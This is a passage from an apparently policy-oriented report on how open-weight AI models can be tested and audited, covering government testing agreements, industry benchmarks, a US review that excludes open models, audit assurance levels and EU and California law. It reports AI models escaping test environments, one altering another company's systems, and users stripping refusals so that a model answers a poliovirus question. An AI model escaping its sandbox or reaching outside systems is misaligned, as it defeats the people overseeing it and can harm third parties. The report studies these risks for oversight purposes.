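The second CRADA is with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing someone else's data or model without receiving a copy. An open model's weights are already public, but test questions still need protection. With suitable software, CAISI could test a model on a hosting company's servers without revealing the questions to the host. The same approach could let an assessor search a developer's private training data for particular documents.

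CAISI also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST states that the memorandum will support evaluations during procurement for USAi, a government service that gives federal employees access to AI models. Both parties are public bodies, so this is not a public–private partnership. It may still have more practical effect than either CRADA, because a federal buyer can refuse to use a model that performs badly, while CAISI can't order a developer to do anything. Demand from federal buyers also makes suppliers of encryption software pay for validation.

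Procurement has less influence over a developer that gives its weights away and doesn't sell to the US government, but it can still influence the companies that host the model for federal users. For example, the General Services Administration could require a host to identify its filters and the exact weights and precision it uses, and to report any change.

### Model Risk Bench and the Open Secure AI Alliance

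Companies that make and use open models have started their own testing programme. NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with more than 35 founding partners, including Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't among them. The alliance moved in September to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects.

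The Open Secure AI Alliance aims to give security staff open AI tools that they can inspect, change and run themselves. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argued that defenders without such tools respond too slowly when speed matters most. That is a reason to promote open models as well as to test them.

On 1 December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other alliance members. It includes a shared list of risks, tests for those risks, and further training meant to reduce the problems that the tests find. The tests cover problems such as harmful behaviour, insecure code and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily). Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cisco, Hugging Face, Scale AI and several other companies are contributing.

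Because the tools are public, a small company can test its own fine-tuned copy of an open model, which no government centre will have time to do. Anyone can also inspect the tests and point out mistakes. But developers can train on public test questions, and Model Risk Bench supplies training methods alongside the tests. A developer could use both to train its model until it passes, without learning whether the model has also improved on other questions. A validator should therefore check the result with private questions about the same risks.

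NVIDIA has considerable conflicts of interest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* reported that it announced the package at the same event as its own open model, Nemotron 4 Super. It sells the chips on which most companies run open models, and it is buying Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them, for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA and Microsoft also wrote the list of risks that Artificial Analysis now uses in its safety index. A company that writes such a list can leave out a risk on which its own products do badly, and an outside firm would not correct that omission by scoring every model fairly.

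The tools can still be useful despite these conflicts. Alliance members know a lot about how companies use open models, and a poor score on a test that the developer helped write is strong evidence of a problem, though a good score is weaker evidence that there is none. The alliance could be more useful if it gave outsiders a say in the list of risks and committed its members to publishing results for their own models before release.

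### The US review of new models

The US government set up a voluntary review of new AI models in August 2026, following an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Three unnamed people familiar with the policy told Politico that the review would examine the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review would not apply to open-weight models.

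*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check how it defines an open model, or whether a developer could avoid review by promising to release the weights later. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion of open-weight models partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models.

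A centre with $10 million a year can't test everything, so it is reasonable to start with the most capable models. This would often put closed models first, because leading open models trail the best closed ones by several months. But the reasoning supports choosing models by ability, not by how their developers release them. An open model that matches a closed one the government considered worth reviewing deserves at least as much attention, because the developer can't withdraw an open model after a mistake.

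Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a badly configured test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy points out that it makes no sense for the exclusion to exempt the later model from review just because its weights will be public.

In September, leaders of several AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of their work. AP reported that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether the companies carry out these reviews.

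### Is review pointless if users can remove the safeguards?

Some opponents of reviewing open models argue that it would test the wrong thing. After a government approved a model that refuses to help with weapons, someone could remove the refusals within minutes and publish the altered copy. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked one such altered model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the instructions would have worked.

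MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model to imitate their answers (distillation). He argues that a safeguard shouldn't be left out just because people can remove it.

His comparison with closed models is weak. Someone who distils a closed model has to send it many questions, and the developer may notice and close the account. Fine-tuning a closed model usually happens on the developer's own servers, where the developer can check the training data. Nobody can monitor a downloaded copy, and removing its refusals takes much less work than training an imitation.

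MacCarthy's better point is that most people won't alter the model, and an unaltered model can still cause harm. He cites security researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Safeguards and careful training can reduce accidents like this even if they don't stop a determined attacker.

The objection also applies only to reviews that measure refusals alone. A modification test before release measures what the model can do once its refusals are removed. If the result is alarming, the developer can still keep the weights private and retrain the model on filtered data.

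Deciding what should happen when a model fails is harder. MacCarthy wants the US to ban dangerous models that fail a mandatory review. Critics reply that a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, since attackers abroad could still download the weights. MacCarthy compares this objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He argues that a ban would at least apply to large download sites and cloud companies, and would make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary businesses.

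The gun comparison fails because copying a file costs almost nothing, while each new gun has to be made and delivered. But the largest open models are harder to hide than most files, because running them at a useful speed takes expensive equipment. A ban enforced through cloud companies could therefore make them considerably harder to use. It would have less effect on small models, which run on a single machine.

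MacCarthy acknowledges that US law can't easily reach facilities abroad, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow risks such as biological weapons. He adds that the US would have more to bargain with if every model had to pass a safety review to enter the American market. Such a requirement may persuade developers with many paying American customers to cooperate, but it gives those that earn little from the US no strong reason to do so.

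### The case for open release

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged that the models have "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness lets more people find and repair weaknesses. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

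Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack supports the argument about defenders, because closed models had refused to help. But this is only one case, and a closed developer could solve much of the problem by giving trusted security teams a less restricted version. The claim about finding weaknesses is harder to assess. Outsiders can study open weights more thoroughly, but they can't fix other people's copies.

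Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with free models and several of the signatories sell the computing power to run them.

The letter mainly argues against prohibition, so it doesn't conflict with testing before release. Independent results would also make the benefits it describes easier to judge. A security team choosing an open model for defence, for example, needs to know how well the model analyses an attack and whether planted text can hijack it.

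### Private auditors and assurance levels

Private auditors could do work that governments lack the staff or political independence to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | When it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; the auditor relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses a particular system | Now, for advanced models in general |
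| AAL-2 | More access to internal information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at the company | Soon, for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust and a wider examination of the company | After further research |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | After further research |

These levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the model. A company could get a bad result from an AAL-2 audit, while an AAL-1 audit might find nothing wrong because the company hid a problem.

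The proposal covers models no more than a year behind the best available. By CAISI's estimates, the leading open models are within that limit, so their developers would need an AAL-1 audit even though other companies offer stronger models.

Brundage and colleagues define auditing as verification based on non-public information, which could include training records, safety decisions and staff interviews. Downloading the weights therefore wouldn't be enough for such an audit. The higher levels depend on the developer's cooperation, whether its model is open or closed.

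Financial ties to AI companies can threaten auditors' independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose these ties and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want one body to accredit auditors and another to supervise them. The supervisory body would be modelled on the board that Congress created to inspect the auditors of American public companies. That board can punish an audit firm for poor work even when the firm's client is satisfied.

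Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. Their experience explains the proposal's detail, but they could also benefit if audits became standard. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the field's independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators. Accreditation can confirm that an auditor follows accepted methods, but it can't help much where nobody has shown which methods work.

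Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An auditor of a closed model could monitor the live service and withdraw a finding after an update, but an auditor of an open model has to monitor what other people learn to do with it.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a way to get American companies to release tested open models. Leading developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats. The paper recommends granting this protection but requiring any company that uses it to publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

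The proposal responds to the popularity of Chinese open models, which accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. The institute argues that American releases are too irregular for businesses to plan around, and that hosts would compete to offer the new models cheaply.

Unlike most voluntary schemes, this exchange would give developers a reason to accept outside testing. It would also put the evaluator under pressure to pass the model. The developer would want to keep its antitrust protection, and the government would want an American model that could compete with Chinese ones. A fixed schedule would add time pressure, because a proper modification test may take longer than planned.

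The institute admits that a suitable model must be strong enough to beat its Chinese rivals and safe enough to publish, and must not threaten the developer's intellectual property. It believes that such models exist but that the range is narrow. That range could also shift towards more capable models as American and Chinese developers compete, so the scheme could let marginal risks accumulate.

Congress could reduce these problems by setting a fixed danger limit and letting a company keep its legal protection when a model fails. The company would publish an older or weaker model instead, and the evaluator could answer honestly without causing the company to lose that protection.

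### How the law treats open-weight developers

The EU AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. It exempts open models from some duties, such as preparing technical documents for regulators. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The developer must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

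These exemptions end if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test the model, including with hostile prompts. The Act doesn't require the developer to hire an outside tester, but a voluntary EU code of practice calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when the developer can't find a qualified one.

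Computing power is a rough guide to danger. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 calculations a second at 16-bit precision. Even at full speed, that comes to

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24,

which is below the limit. The total could be higher under EU guidance, which also counts computing used to create training data, and regulators can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk.

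People who modify a model usually do not have these duties. Under the EU guidance, they count as the developer of a new model only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be 700,000 GPU-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Removing the model's refusals can cost a few dollars, which is far below that threshold.

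The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. This gives an outside test more force in the EU than CAISI's results have in the US, although neither body can recall existing copies.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. They can meet the disclosure requirement by stating that no outside evaluators were involved.

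Before choosing a tester, a partnership should also get legal advice on whether California's auditor registry and Illinois's audit law cover the developer, whether a government institute's work would count as an audit, and which results the developer would have to disclose. Registration provides evidence about an auditor but not about the models it has examined.

### Terms to settle in writing

The agreement should begin with the claim under test, which for an open model means specifying the exact files, the set-up for running them and the languages covered. If the claim covers altered copies, the partners should agree on the kinds of modification and a budget for each. They can't promise to cover every derivative, because Alibaba's Qwen models alone have 151,448 on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute. A practical compromise is to test the few most popular derivatives and tell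 users of the others that the result doesn't apply to their copies.

The tester needs the final weights far enough ahead of release to have time to retrain them. The developer should also hand over its internal results, prompts and scoring rules, and the report should name anything the developer withholds. The tester may need to keep its questions secret from the developer until the work is finished.

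Whoever pays should commit the money before testing starts and be unable to reduce it after a bad result. Developers could pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the testers, so that no developer can choose a lenient one. Taxpayers could fund the testing instead, as Wong suggested in her proposal for the R Street Institute, although the events at CAISI show that public money doesn't prevent political pressure. The budget should include retesting, because a partnership that spends everything on the first report can't test the model against new attacks.

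The contract should be most precise about publication, since both developers and governments may want to hide unfavourable results. It could give the developer two weeks to correct factual errors and then require publication within 30 days, whatever the result. If one partner refuses to publish, the other should be free to do so alone. The public report can leave out details that would help an attacker, but it should disclose the omission and still give the overall finding. The contract should also specify the wording the developer may use in advertising.

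Every report should have an expiry date. Six months would be reasonable for a leading open model. The agreement should also list the events that require an earlier retest, such as an accident that contradicts the findings. It should specify who watches for these events, because the developer may have moved on to its next model.

Finally, the partners should agree on what counts as a failure, and what each will do about it, before they see any scores. If a model fails before release, the developer should keep the weights private until it has corrected the problem and the tester has repeated the tests with new questions. If the developer won't accept that condition, the tester can still do useful work, but nobody should describe the result as approval to release. The agreement should also say who warns users and hosts about faults found after release. A public partner should name the agency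 that will decide whether to restrict the model, because CAISSI and UK AISI can't restrict it themselves.
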